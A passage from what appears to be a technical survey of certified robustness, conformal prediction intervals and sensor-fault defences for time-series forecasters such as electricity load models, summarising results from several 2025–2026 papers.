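- Robust inference calibrates on clean data as usual. For each new input, it bounds the forecast over every window within the budget and widens the interval accordingly.
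- Robust calibration computes the largest error an attacker could cause in each calibration case and takes the quantile of these worst-case errors. New inputs need no verification.

In the second version, the operator computes the shifts at clean calibration windows. The proof works because the error at an attacked window is at most the worst-case error for the true window, and that worst-case error is exchangeable with those from calibration.

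If Δ is the same at every window, both versions give q + Δ. Otherwise, robust inference widens the intervals most where the forecaster is most fragile, while robust calibration adds the same amount everywhere. Robust inference also lets the operator change the budget r from hour to hour, which would require recalibrating each time under robust calibration.

### VRCP on three regression tasks

The regression experiments used three simulated games in which agents move in two dimensions. In Adversary, two agents try to reach a landmark while avoiding an opponent. In Spread, three agents cooperate to stay close to three landmarks. In Push, an opponent tries to keep one agent away from a landmark. The networks took the starting positions as input and predicted a lower and an upper quantile of the total reward over five steps.

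Jeary and colleagues generated 5,000 random starting states for each game and simulated 25 runs from each. They used 1,000 states for training, 2,000 for calibration and 2,000 for testing. A one-step gradient attack altered each test input within an ℓ∞ budget. Each table cell gives coverage under attack and mean interval width, averaged over 50 random splits of the data.

| Task | Budget | Ordinary intervals | Robust inference | Robust calibration |
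|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 0.01 | 87.1%, 0.480 | 92.8%, 0.605 | 91.0%, 0.534 |
| | 0.02 | 83.4%, 0.484 | 95.1%, 0.673 | 92.3%, 0.606 |
| | 0.04 | 74.5%, 0.490 | 98.5%, 0.855 | 96.6%, 0.806 |
| Spread | 0.01 | 86.4%, 0.595 | 92.9%, 0.690 | 90.8%, 0.663 |
| | 0.02 | 83.4%, 0.602 | 95.8%, 0.769 | 93.5%, 0.762 |
| | 0.04 | 76.8%, 0.612 | 99.1%, 0.992 | 97.7%, 1.054 |
| Push | 0.01 | 89.1%, 0.643 | 91.7%, 0.687 | 90.5%, 0.674 |
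| | 0.02 | 87.5%, 0.646 | 93.4%, 0.721 | 91.0%, 0.711 |
| | 0.04 | 84.1%, 0.652 | 96.1%, 0.800 | 92.4%, 0.795 |

If the 90% target from the image tests also applies here, ordinary intervals missed it and both repairs met it in every row. At the smallest budget, the repairs made the intervals 5% to 26% wider. At the largest budget, the intervals were 22% wider on Push and up to 74% wider on Adversary. Robust calibration gave narrower intervals than the other repair in eight of the nine rows.

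At the largest budget, the repaired intervals covered up to 99% of the outcomes, which may be because the bounds were loose, the one-step attack was weak, or both. The task is also easier than forecasting a time series, because the starting states are drawn independently. This makes the data exchangeable, and no two inputs share a reading.

### Lipschitz bounds and a single noisy copy

In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) avoid verification by training networks with a known Lipschitz constant L. The interval around a point forecast then has half-width q + L·r at every window, which takes almost no extra computation.

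On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.02, their prediction sets contained an average of 111 labels and covered 97.4% of the images, against a target of 90%. The CDF-based method, with 1,024 noisy copies, returned all 1,000 labels and took 7.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 seconds for theirs. Their method does not yet extend to ℓ∞ budgets.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, reduce smoothing to one model run per input. For a forecaster, the operator would take these steps:

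1. Add random noise once to each calibration window and record the errors.
2. Calibrate for a higher coverage than the target, Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ). For a 90% target and r/σ = 0.4, this is 95.4%.
3. Add fresh noise to the received window, run the forecaster once, and put the calibrated interval around the result.

Independent noise leaves the calibration and test errors exchangeable, so the interval has 95.4% coverage without an attack. The Gaussian shift bound limits how far an attack can lower the chance of coverage at any one window. This bound is a convex function of the chance of coverage without an attack, so its average over all windows is at least its value at 95.4%, which is 90% here. The guarantee averages over the noise, so an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break it.

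The method needs many past errors if the budget is large relative to the noise. With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.37, it has to calibrate for 99.7% coverage, which takes about 350 past errors. Zargarbashi and colleagues used about 205 calibration images in this setting, and the sets contained all ten labels. Raising r to 0.98 at the same σ would take about ten million past errors, but about 90 would be enough if σ were also 0.98.

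In the linear example, a cap of 0.5 MW on each of three readings corresponds to an ℓ2 budget of 0.87 MW. With the best noise level, the single-copy method gives a half-width of about 3.3 MW, compared with 2.5 MW for q + Δ. The comparison favours q + Δ because Δ is known exactly for a linear model. The single-copy method is more useful for a large pretrained forecaster that no verifier can handle.

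On ImageNet, the single-copy sets were about as small as those from an earlier smoothing method with 64 to 128 runs per image. Processing 5,000 images took under three minutes instead of almost six hours, but the sets varied more from one noise draw to the next. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with ten labels, the single-copy sets were smaller at small radii than the published sets from VRCP and Lipschitz-bounded networks. But the single-copy test used a large pretrained vision model, which may explain some of the difference.

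Apart from VRCP's three games, the evidence for these methods comes from classification or related image tasks. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the CDF-based bounds on two image datasets and a network of scientific papers. They tested the single-copy method on image classification and segmentation, and note that its proof also holds for regression. Massena and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues tested only on images.

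### Auditing intervals without widening them

An operator who wants to keep narrow intervals can instead calculate how far an attack could reduce their coverage. The operator takes clean cases not used in calibration and counts those in which the outcome stays inside the interval under every permitted perturbation. For a point forecast, these are the cases where the error plus Δ is at most q.

In the Gaussian example, this is true in about 78% of cases. If the operator counts 783 such cases out of 1,000, they can use the binomial distribution to conclude with 99% confidence that coverage under any attack within the budget is at least about 75%. An operator who accepts that coverage during an attack can keep the half-width of 2.0 MW.

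Massena and colleagues prove a version that holds for all budgets at once, so the operator does not have to guess the attacker's budget. For 1,000 cases, this version replaces the 1% chance of error with about 0.0005%, and the bound in the example falls to about 72%.

They also found a mistake in earlier audits by Gendler and colleagues and by Zargarbashi and colleagues. Both groups calculated the bound from the same calibration data they had used to set the threshold. The bound therefore depends on the same random draw as the threshold, but both groups treated the bound as a fixed number in their proofs. The separate evaluation set corrects this but requires extra data.

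### Calibrating on attacked data

If nobody can compute a useful Δ, the operator can attack the calibration data and measure the resulting errors. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, November 2025) analyses this approach for classifiers. If the test-time attack has the same form and strength as the calibration attack, the calibration and test cases are exchangeable again, and the usual coverage guarantee holds.

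The strength of the later attack is normally unknown. Qian and Xing show that coverage rises with the strength of the calibration attack, and that a given calibration keeps coverage within a tolerance band for a range of later attack strengths. A stronger calibration attack shifts this range upwards without widening it.

The Gaussian example shows the same effect. Suppose the attack always moves the forecast away from the outcome, and the operator wants coverage between 87% and 93%. With clean calibration, coverage stays in this range for shifts of up to 0.16 MW. After calibration with a shift of 0.5 MW, coverage stays in the range for shifts between 0.30 and 0.66 MW. Smaller shifts raise coverage above 93%, and a shift of 1 MW reduces coverage to 78%.

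The theorems assume that both attacks are small, that the scores have a smooth density, and that the attacker follows the gradient of the model's loss. They do not cover an attacker who finds a more damaging attack, as the black-box search did against the forecaster TimeMoE. The published range also looks slightly too long, because the estimation error shortens it at one end and lengthens it at the other. An error of unknown sign should shorten it at both ends.

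### Altered calibration data

The discussion so far has assumed clean calibration data. An attacker who can alter past records might make past errors look smaller, which would narrow every later interval. Zargarbashi and colleagues derived what they describe as the first conformal guarantee against such tampering. Their method considers every way an attacker could have altered up to k calibration cases and uses the most conservative threshold.

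Suppose a load forecaster's half-width is normally the K-th smallest past error, and falsified outcomes have altered k of the recorded errors. The alterations can have lowered at most k errors below the correct half-width, so the (K + k)-th smallest recorded error is always large enough. With the nine errors from the previous section, an 80% interval normally uses the eighth smallest, 3.1 MW. To tolerate one altered error, the operator uses the ninth, 4.5 MW. Nine errors are too few to tolerate two alterations.

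With 1,000 past errors and a 90% target, the operator can tolerate up to 99 altered errors. The table shows the interval's half-width for Gaussian errors if none of the records were in fact altered.

| Altered errors tolerated | Half-width |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 MW |
| 10 | 2.1 MW |
| 50 | 2.4 MW |
| 90 | 3.1 MW |
| 99 | 4.0 MW |

If the attacker can alter the input windows but not the outcomes, each past error is wrong by at most Δ. Adding Δ to the half-width therefore allows for any number of altered past windows. Adding a second Δ covers an attack on the new window and brings the half-width to 3.0 MW in the example.

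Zargarbashi and colleagues measured how many labels robustness adds to a prediction set, rather than how much it widens an interval. On CIFAR-10, falsifying one label in the calibration set reduced ordinary coverage from 89.7% to 87.2%, and falsifying two reduced it to 85.9%. Allowing for two falsified labels restored coverage to 90.1% but raised the average set size on clean data from 1.41 to 1.62 labels.

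In a separate test, the attacker altered the images within an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. The prediction sets averaged 1.76 of the ten labels when they allowed for three altered images, and 7.32 when they allowed for changes to every calibration image.

### What carries over to time series

The q + Δ argument uses exchangeability only to show that the clean error is at most q with the stated probability. If a change of regime has reduced clean coverage to 84%, the widened intervals still have at least 84% coverage under attack. The operator can therefore add Δ to any interval around a point forecast, including weighted ones, and keep at least the coverage it has on clean data. Robust calibration and the single-copy method depend more on exchangeability, because their proofs compare worst-case or noisy errors across cases.

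The argument still holds when windows overlap. If the clean error at some hour is at most q, the widened interval contains the outcome at that hour, whatever the attacker does at other hours. Over a day, the widened intervals under attack therefore miss no more often than the ordinary intervals would have on clean data. This requires the attack to stay within the budget in every window. A cap on each reading guarantees this, but with an ℓ2 budget, the operator has to count every altered reading in a window.

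Overlapping windows weaken an audit because its binomial calculation assumes independent cases. Among 1,000 windows that start an hour apart and last 96 hours each, only about ten share no readings, so the true uncertainty may be much larger than the calculated value.

In a time series, a false reading also affects calibration twice. It is the recorded outcome for one forecast and part of the input for later ones. If each reading can be off by up to c, a recorded error can differ from the true clean error by up to Δ + c. The operator has to add that amount for the past data and another Δ for the new window, so the half-width becomes

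q′ + 2Δ + c,

where q′ is the half-width from the recorded errors. With q′ = 2.0, Δ = 0.5 and c = 0.5, this is 3.5 MW. An operator who can calibrate on data from before the attack needs only 2.5 MW.

Forecasters that feed their own predictions back as inputs need a separate Δ for each hour ahead. For example, the forecaster that continues the latest trend has weights 1.5 and −0.5. If an attacker can change each reading by at most 0.5 MW, the first forecast can move by up to 1.0 MW. The weights for the second hour are 1.75 and −0.75, so the second forecast can move by up to 1.25 MW, and adding only 1.0 MW to its interval's half-width would be too little.

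The proof also assumes that the attack does not change the outcome. If a false forecast leads the operator to raise prices and customers use less power, the load will differ from what it would have been under the clean forecast. The clean error then gives no information about the new outcome.

### Combining a budget with online intervals

For sequential data, Qian and Xing point to a 2022 paper by Bastani and colleagues on conformal guarantees that hold against an adversary. Adaptive conformal inference takes time to adjust to an attack, and an input budget could protect the intervals in the meantime.

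Adding Δ to an online method's half-width is not enough to keep coverage under attack. In quiet months, a half-width of 2.5 MW covers 96% of outcomes, so a method with a 90% target narrows the intervals until the half-width, including Δ, is back to 2.0 MW. The intervals then have no extra width when an attack begins, and coverage can fall to 78%.

The operator can prevent this by issuing the widened interval but updating the method with the hits and misses of the original interval. In quiet months, the original interval then stays near 2.0 MW and the widened one near 2.5 MW. In the long run, the original interval misses 10% of outcomes, so the widened interval misses at most 10%.

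A patient attacker who can predict the outcomes could still get around this. The attacker first moves every forecast 0.5 MW towards the outcome, which makes the errors look smaller, and the method narrows its half-width to about 1.5 MW before adding Δ. The issued half-width is therefore only 2.0 MW when the attacker starts pushing forecasts away from the outcomes. Adding 2Δ instead, the same allowance that altered calibration windows require, would restore the half-width to 2.5 MW.

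## What a certificate secures in a working system

Suppose an operator has proved that errors of up to 0.5 MW in each reading cannot move a load forecast by more than 2 MW. The proof covers the forecasting model, but the working system also includes meters, software that cleans and rescales their readings, and people or programs that act on the forecast. In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make such a system secure and may make it less so. They write mainly about classifiers, but most of their premises also apply to forecasters.

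### The argument and the replies

Cullen and colleagues' central premise is that altered inputs can have certificates too, so a certificate does not reveal an attack. They conclude that only the absence of a certificate is reliable information. A defender of certificates can reply that the guarantee holds whether or not anyone notices the attack, and Cullen and colleagues accept that a label cannot change if the attacker stays within the certified budget. The operator still has to use knowledge of the meters to establish that budget.

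Some argue that an attacker can switch to a norm the certificate was not designed for, but the defender can convert the attacker's limits into the certificate's norm in advance, except in cases such as a meter whose clock is wrong.

The defender can keep the certified radii private, as the paper recommends, which weakens another premise, that certificates help attackers by showing them where not to search. Knowing the radius also doesn't create an attack inside it.

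Cullen and colleagues add that certified radii are often too small to cover even changes nobody would notice, and that a radius of 2 is hard to interpret unless one knows how far apart typical inputs are. Interpreting the radius is easier for meter readings, because an operator can compare a radius in megawatts with the meter's rated accuracy. They also find that published work gives practitioners too little information to choose between methods. Competitions such as VNN-COMP compare bound-propagation tools under common conditions, but not smoothing or Lipschitz-bounded networks.

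The paper's last premise is that the word "certified" may lead users to drop other security measures. The paper argues that this false confidence could outweigh the benefit of partial protection. Its support is an analogy to privacy guarantees that became advertising, rather than a study of people who use certificates. A defender of certificates can therefore accept the mathematics and still dispute the conclusion that certificates harm security.

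### Between the meter and the model

Researchers usually compute a certificate at the model's input, after other software has changed the readings. That software can turn a small error at the meter into a large one. For example, a cleaning rule might replace any reading above 80 MW with the previous one. If the true reading is 79.9 MW and the previous one was 60 MW, an attacker who adds 0.2 MW triggers the rule, and the model receives 60 MW. The attacker has stayed well within a 0.5 MW budget at the meter but changed the model's input by 19.9 MW.

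Gap filling has a similar effect. If the software fills gaps by repeating the last value, an attacker who blocks a meter's messages while the load climbs from 40 to 60 MW keeps the model's input at 40 MW without falsifying any reading.

Rescaling can change what the budget means. Many forecasters subtract the mean m of the received window, divide by its standard deviation s, run a network g on the result, and convert back:

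f(x) = m + s · g((x − m)/s).

If an attacker adds 5 MW to every reading, m rises by 5 MW and the network's input stays the same. The perturbation is therefore zero under a certificate for g, but the forecast still rises by 5 MW.

A single false reading can also alter the scaled values of all the others. In a 96-hour window with a mean of 50 MW and a standard deviation of 10 MW, raising one reading from 50 to 250 MW increases the standard deviation to 22.6 MW. A budget of 0.1 scaled units then corresponds to 2.3 MW instead of 1 MW. A correct reading of 70 MW, itself unchanged, moves from 2.0 to 0.8 scaled units, which is far more than the budget allows.

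Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues found results consistent with this in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026). They tested RevIN, a form of per-window rescaling, and measured how many times larger the error became under the most damaging sensor fault. RevIN increased this ratio on all four datasets, by an average of 0.05 to 0.27, although it reduced the error on clean data on two of them. They suggest that faults distort the window's mean and standard deviation, but they did not isolate the cause.

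The operator can fix m and s in advance, using data the attacker cannot reach, or certify the whole chain from the raw readings. With randomized smoothing, the second option means adding the noise before the cleaning step, which works because the Gaussian shift bound holds for any function of the noisy readings. A bound-propagation tool has to include the cleaning rule and the division by s. If each reading can be off by at most c, then m and s can each change by at most c, which gives the tool its starting ranges.

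### Between the forecast and the decision

A limit on how far an attack can move the forecast also limits how much the attack can add to the operator's costs, provided that cost changes gradually with the forecast. Suppose the operator schedules exactly the forecast load, each missing megawatt costs $200 and each surplus megawatt costs $30. An attack that moves the forecast by at most 2 MW can then add at most $400 to the hour's cost, whatever the load turns out to be. In general, the limit is the tolerance ε times the steepest slope of the cost curve. This limit covers only the cost added by the attack, so if the clean forecast is 10 MW too low, the operator still loses $2,000.

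Many decisions are yes-or-no. Suppose the operator starts a reserve generator whenever the forecast exceeds 60 MW, and an attack can shift the forecast by at most ε = 2 MW. If the received forecast is 59 MW, the untampered forecast may have been as high as 61 MW, so the attack may have changed the decision. The decision is safe from the attack only if the received forecast is below 58 MW or above 62 MW.

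Cullen and colleagues ask how later steps in a system should use a certificate. One answer is to send forecasts between 58 and 62 MW for a second check. An attacker who can choose when to act will wait for an hour when the forecast falls in that range.

### Certified budgets and broken sensors

Sensors also fail without an attacker, and the resulting errors often exceed a typical certified budget. Windmann and colleagues cite aerospace studies that report constant errors of 1.2% to 60% of a sensor's nominal value. For a load of 50 MW, that is 0.6 to 30 MW, so even the smallest error exceeds a budget of 0.5 MW. Several sensors can also fail together. In one case they cite, a low battery affected every temperature sensor on a buoy.

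The benchmark simulates eight faults in windows of 96 hourly readings. The severity of each fault varies evenly from zero to a maximum. The table gives the size of six faults at maximum severity, in standard deviations of the series. The last two columns are new calculations for one series. For every fault except offset, noise and spike, the calculations assume that the series follows a smooth daily cycle.

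| Fault | Effect at maximum severity | Largest error in a reading | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset ("drift") | Adds 0.75 to every reading | 0.75 | 7.3 |
| Attenuation | Multiplies every reading by 0.25 | 1.1 | 7.3 |
| Noise | Adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 | about 2.7 | about 9.8 |
| Spike | Adds 7.5 to one reading | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Stuck sensor | Repeats one value for 95 hours | 1.4 to 2.8 | 9.8 to 17.0 |
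| Missing data | Fills a 48-hour gap with the last value | 1.4 to 2.8 | 6.9 to 12.0 |

The other two faults stretch or compress time in half of the window.

A cap of 0.1 on each reading, which corresponds to an ℓ2 budget of 0.98, covers only the mildest 13% of the offsets and 1.3% of the spikes. Covering the largest offset with ordinary smoothing would take noise of almost two standard deviations on every reading, even with 100,000 noisy copies.

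The certificate for constant offsets, which relies on adding the same random number to every reading in a copy of the input, does much better. With σ = 0.25 and an offset of 0.75, it guarantees that the median forecast stays between the 0.13th and 99.87th percentiles of the forecasts made without the offset. A few thousand noisy copies are enough to estimate those percentiles.

Stuck and missing sensors are harder to certify against because the true values are gone, so a certificate would have to cover every window that might have occurred. However, a long run of identical readings is usually easy to recognise.

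The benchmark measures how much these faults affect forecasts. The table shows the mean squared error of six of the seven forecasters, first on clean data and then under the most damaging type of fault, averaged over all severities.

| Forecaster | Beijing air quality | Wind turbine output | Electricity transformer | Road traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying past values | 0.353 → 0.477 | 0.389 → 0.514 | 0.634 → 0.817 | 1.270 → 1.537 |
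| DLinear (linear) | 0.329 → 0.536 | 0.340 → 0.428 | 0.438 → 0.548 | 0.684 → 0.806 |
| GRU (recurrent) | 0.281 → 0.352 | 0.346 → 0.368 | 0.664 → 0.707 | 0.726 → 0.932 |
| ModernTCN (convolutional) | 0.301 → 0.452 | 0.336 → 0.397 | 0.462 → 0.562 | 0.575 → 0.728 |
| PatchTST (transformer) | 0.338 → 0.465 | 0.354 → 0.426 | 0.431 → 0.566 | 0.453 → 0.759 |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 0.349 → 0.429 | 0.401 → 0.466 | 0.496 → 0.718 | 0.602 → 1.150 |

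On traffic data, PatchTST was the most accurate without faults, but ModernTCN was slightly more accurate under its worst fault. Chronos-2's error nearly doubled. Noise and other errors in the recorded values reduced accuracy the most on the first two datasets, where the models forecast a single series. Stuck sensors and missing data generally reduced it the most on the other two, where the models forecast every series. When the transformer models predicted only the oil temperature, six hours ahead, the worst fault multiplied their error by 5.6 to 7.5.

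Accuracy on clean data did not reveal these weaknesses. When Windmann and colleagues retrained PatchTST on the air-quality data with a different random seed, its clean error barely changed, from 0.338 to 0.333, but its error under the worst fault rose from 0.465 to 1.154 because the new version reacted strongly to spikes.

Smoothing with a trimmed mean changed the ratio of worst-fault to clean error by no more than 0.002 on average on three of the datasets. Its settings were chosen by clean accuracy, which probably favoured very little noise. Training on attacked data reduced the ratio by 0.136 on the air quality data but raised it by 0.023 on the traffic data.

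The benchmark simulates faults one at a time and does not estimate how common they are in practice. Windmann and colleagues therefore state that their scores cannot certify safety or set operating limits.

### Detecting and repairing false readings

*Detect, Repair and Audit* describes a defence that acts on the readings before they reach a pretrained forecaster. Six small models examine different features of each window, such as the time of day and how well the forecaster predicts the later part of the window. A seventh model combines their results and accepts or rejects the window. The system repairs a rejected window by reducing its rapid fluctuations, using a similar clean past window from the same customer as a guide. If none is similar enough, the system issues a simple persistence forecast.

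The best version had an F1 score above 0.91 on three electricity datasets under two existing attacks. Half of the test windows were attacked, far more than an operator would normally see. In a comparison of ways to combine the models, this version rejected 2.2% of clean windows. At that rate, an hourly forecaster would have about 193 false alarms a year.

The repair step reduced the squared distance between the attacked and clean windows by 35% to 83%. On average, however, the repaired windows were still further from the clean ones than a flat line at the clean window's mean would be. Such a line scores 1 on the paper's distance measure, while the repaired windows scored between 1.6 and 1.9 on two datasets and much higher on the third. Forecasts still improved, and for the forecaster TimeLLM, the squared distance from the clean forecast fell by 39% to 89%.

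Repair is least effective in unusual conditions. In the same season as the reference data, it reduced the distance by 61.8% and made the forecast noticeably worse in 2.1% of cases. For rare events, it reduced the distance by 29.4% and made the forecast noticeably worse in 9.7% of cases, and only 55.1% of rejected windows had a suitable reference. The paper says that the similarity check "screens reference mismatch rather than guaranteeing repair safety".

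The last part of the defence is a language model that searches device logs for signs of an attack and reports them to a human auditor. On a simulated grid, it found 14 of 18 attacks and raised five false alerts in 30 days. It found only two of the four attacks that gradually manipulated measurements, the type most relevant to forecasting. When a quarter of the log was missing, its average detection rate fell from 78% to 67%.

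### Checking predictions against physics

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) protects a system that predicts how many more cycles an engine can run and uses a language model to order maintenance. Its monitor relies on the fact that an engine's remaining life never rises, and falls by at most one cycle for each cycle run. The monitor carries the last 30 accepted predictions forward to the present, takes their median, and calls a human if the new prediction is too far from what that history allows.

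Conformal calibration on whole engine histories sets the monitor's threshold for sending a window to a human. If the engines are exchangeable, the monitor sends on average at most a chosen share, such as 5%, of a clean engine's windows. A 5% limit requires at least 19 engine histories. Arunkumar and colleagues state that the prediction intervals have no coverage guarantee under attack.

The monitor also limits the damage from an undetected attack, which can move the prediction by at most the distance to the alarm threshold, however much it changes the readings. Unlike an ordinary certificate, this limit does not require an input budget, but it does depend on the accepted history being genuine.

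On 10,196 windows of simulated engine data, an attacker who knew the thresholds and altered one window could cause an unnecessary maintenance order without detection in 4.6% of healthy cases. This rose to 52.9% with a fixed range of permitted values instead of the engine's history. The monitor sent 2.7% of clean windows to a human.

The same experiments show why a detector needs testing against attackers who adapt to it. A statistical detector of unusual windows stopped every harmful result of a fixed attack, but when the attacker optimised against the detector's threshold, 50.4% of healthy windows produced a false alarm. *Detect, Repair and Audit* did not test its detector against an attack designed to evade it.

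An attacker can still get past the physics check by moving each prediction slightly, so that the accepted history gradually shifts too. This raised the share of false maintenance orders to 63.8%. Updating the history only at inspections every 25 cycles reduced that share to 48.0%. An attacker who only wanted to stop the system could trigger the alarm in 96.1% of cases, and the paper offers no defence against that.

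Arunkumar and colleagues also added a check that the language model's decision matches the prediction. Used alone, this check raised the rate of harmful decisions under a sensor attack from 54% to 88%, because it forced decisions to match false predictions. With both checks, the rate was 12%.

Electricity load can rise or fall, so no equally strict rule applies to load forecasting. An operator could limit the hourly change to the largest plausible value, but this looser limit would let an attacker alter the inputs more.

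### Poisoned training data

All these certificates treat the trained model as fixed, but an attacker can change the model by altering its training data. For regression, a median gives a simple guarantee against this. The operator divides the historical readings into 101 separate stretches, trains one model on each, and issues the median of their forecasts. Each altered reading can affect only one model, so if an attacker alters ten readings by any amount, the median stays between the 41st and 61st of the 101 ranked forecasts that unaltered data would have produced.

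The guarantee holds only if the attacker alters a limited number of readings, so it does not cover a meter that was wrong throughout the history. It also fails if the operator rescales all the data with one shared mean and standard deviation, because a single false reading then affects every model. Each model learns from only about 1% of the data, which may reduce accuracy.

### Standards and audits

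Cullen and colleagues say that two general frameworks treat the governance of AI systems as continuous monitoring and assessment of risk: the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001:2022 and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST. They suggest that small organisations may be able to satisfy auditors simply by recording their certificates. However, an auditor could learn little from a recorded radius of 0.1 unless the record also gave the units, the scale and the point in the system where the budget applies.

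Grid standards also set time limits. *Detect, Repair and Audit* uses a 16-millisecond limit from IEEE 1646, a standard for messages in electrical substations. Its detection and repair steps took 7.95 milliseconds on average and 14.50 at worst. Smoothing with 100,000 model runs in sequence would be far too slow for a check that delays a control message.
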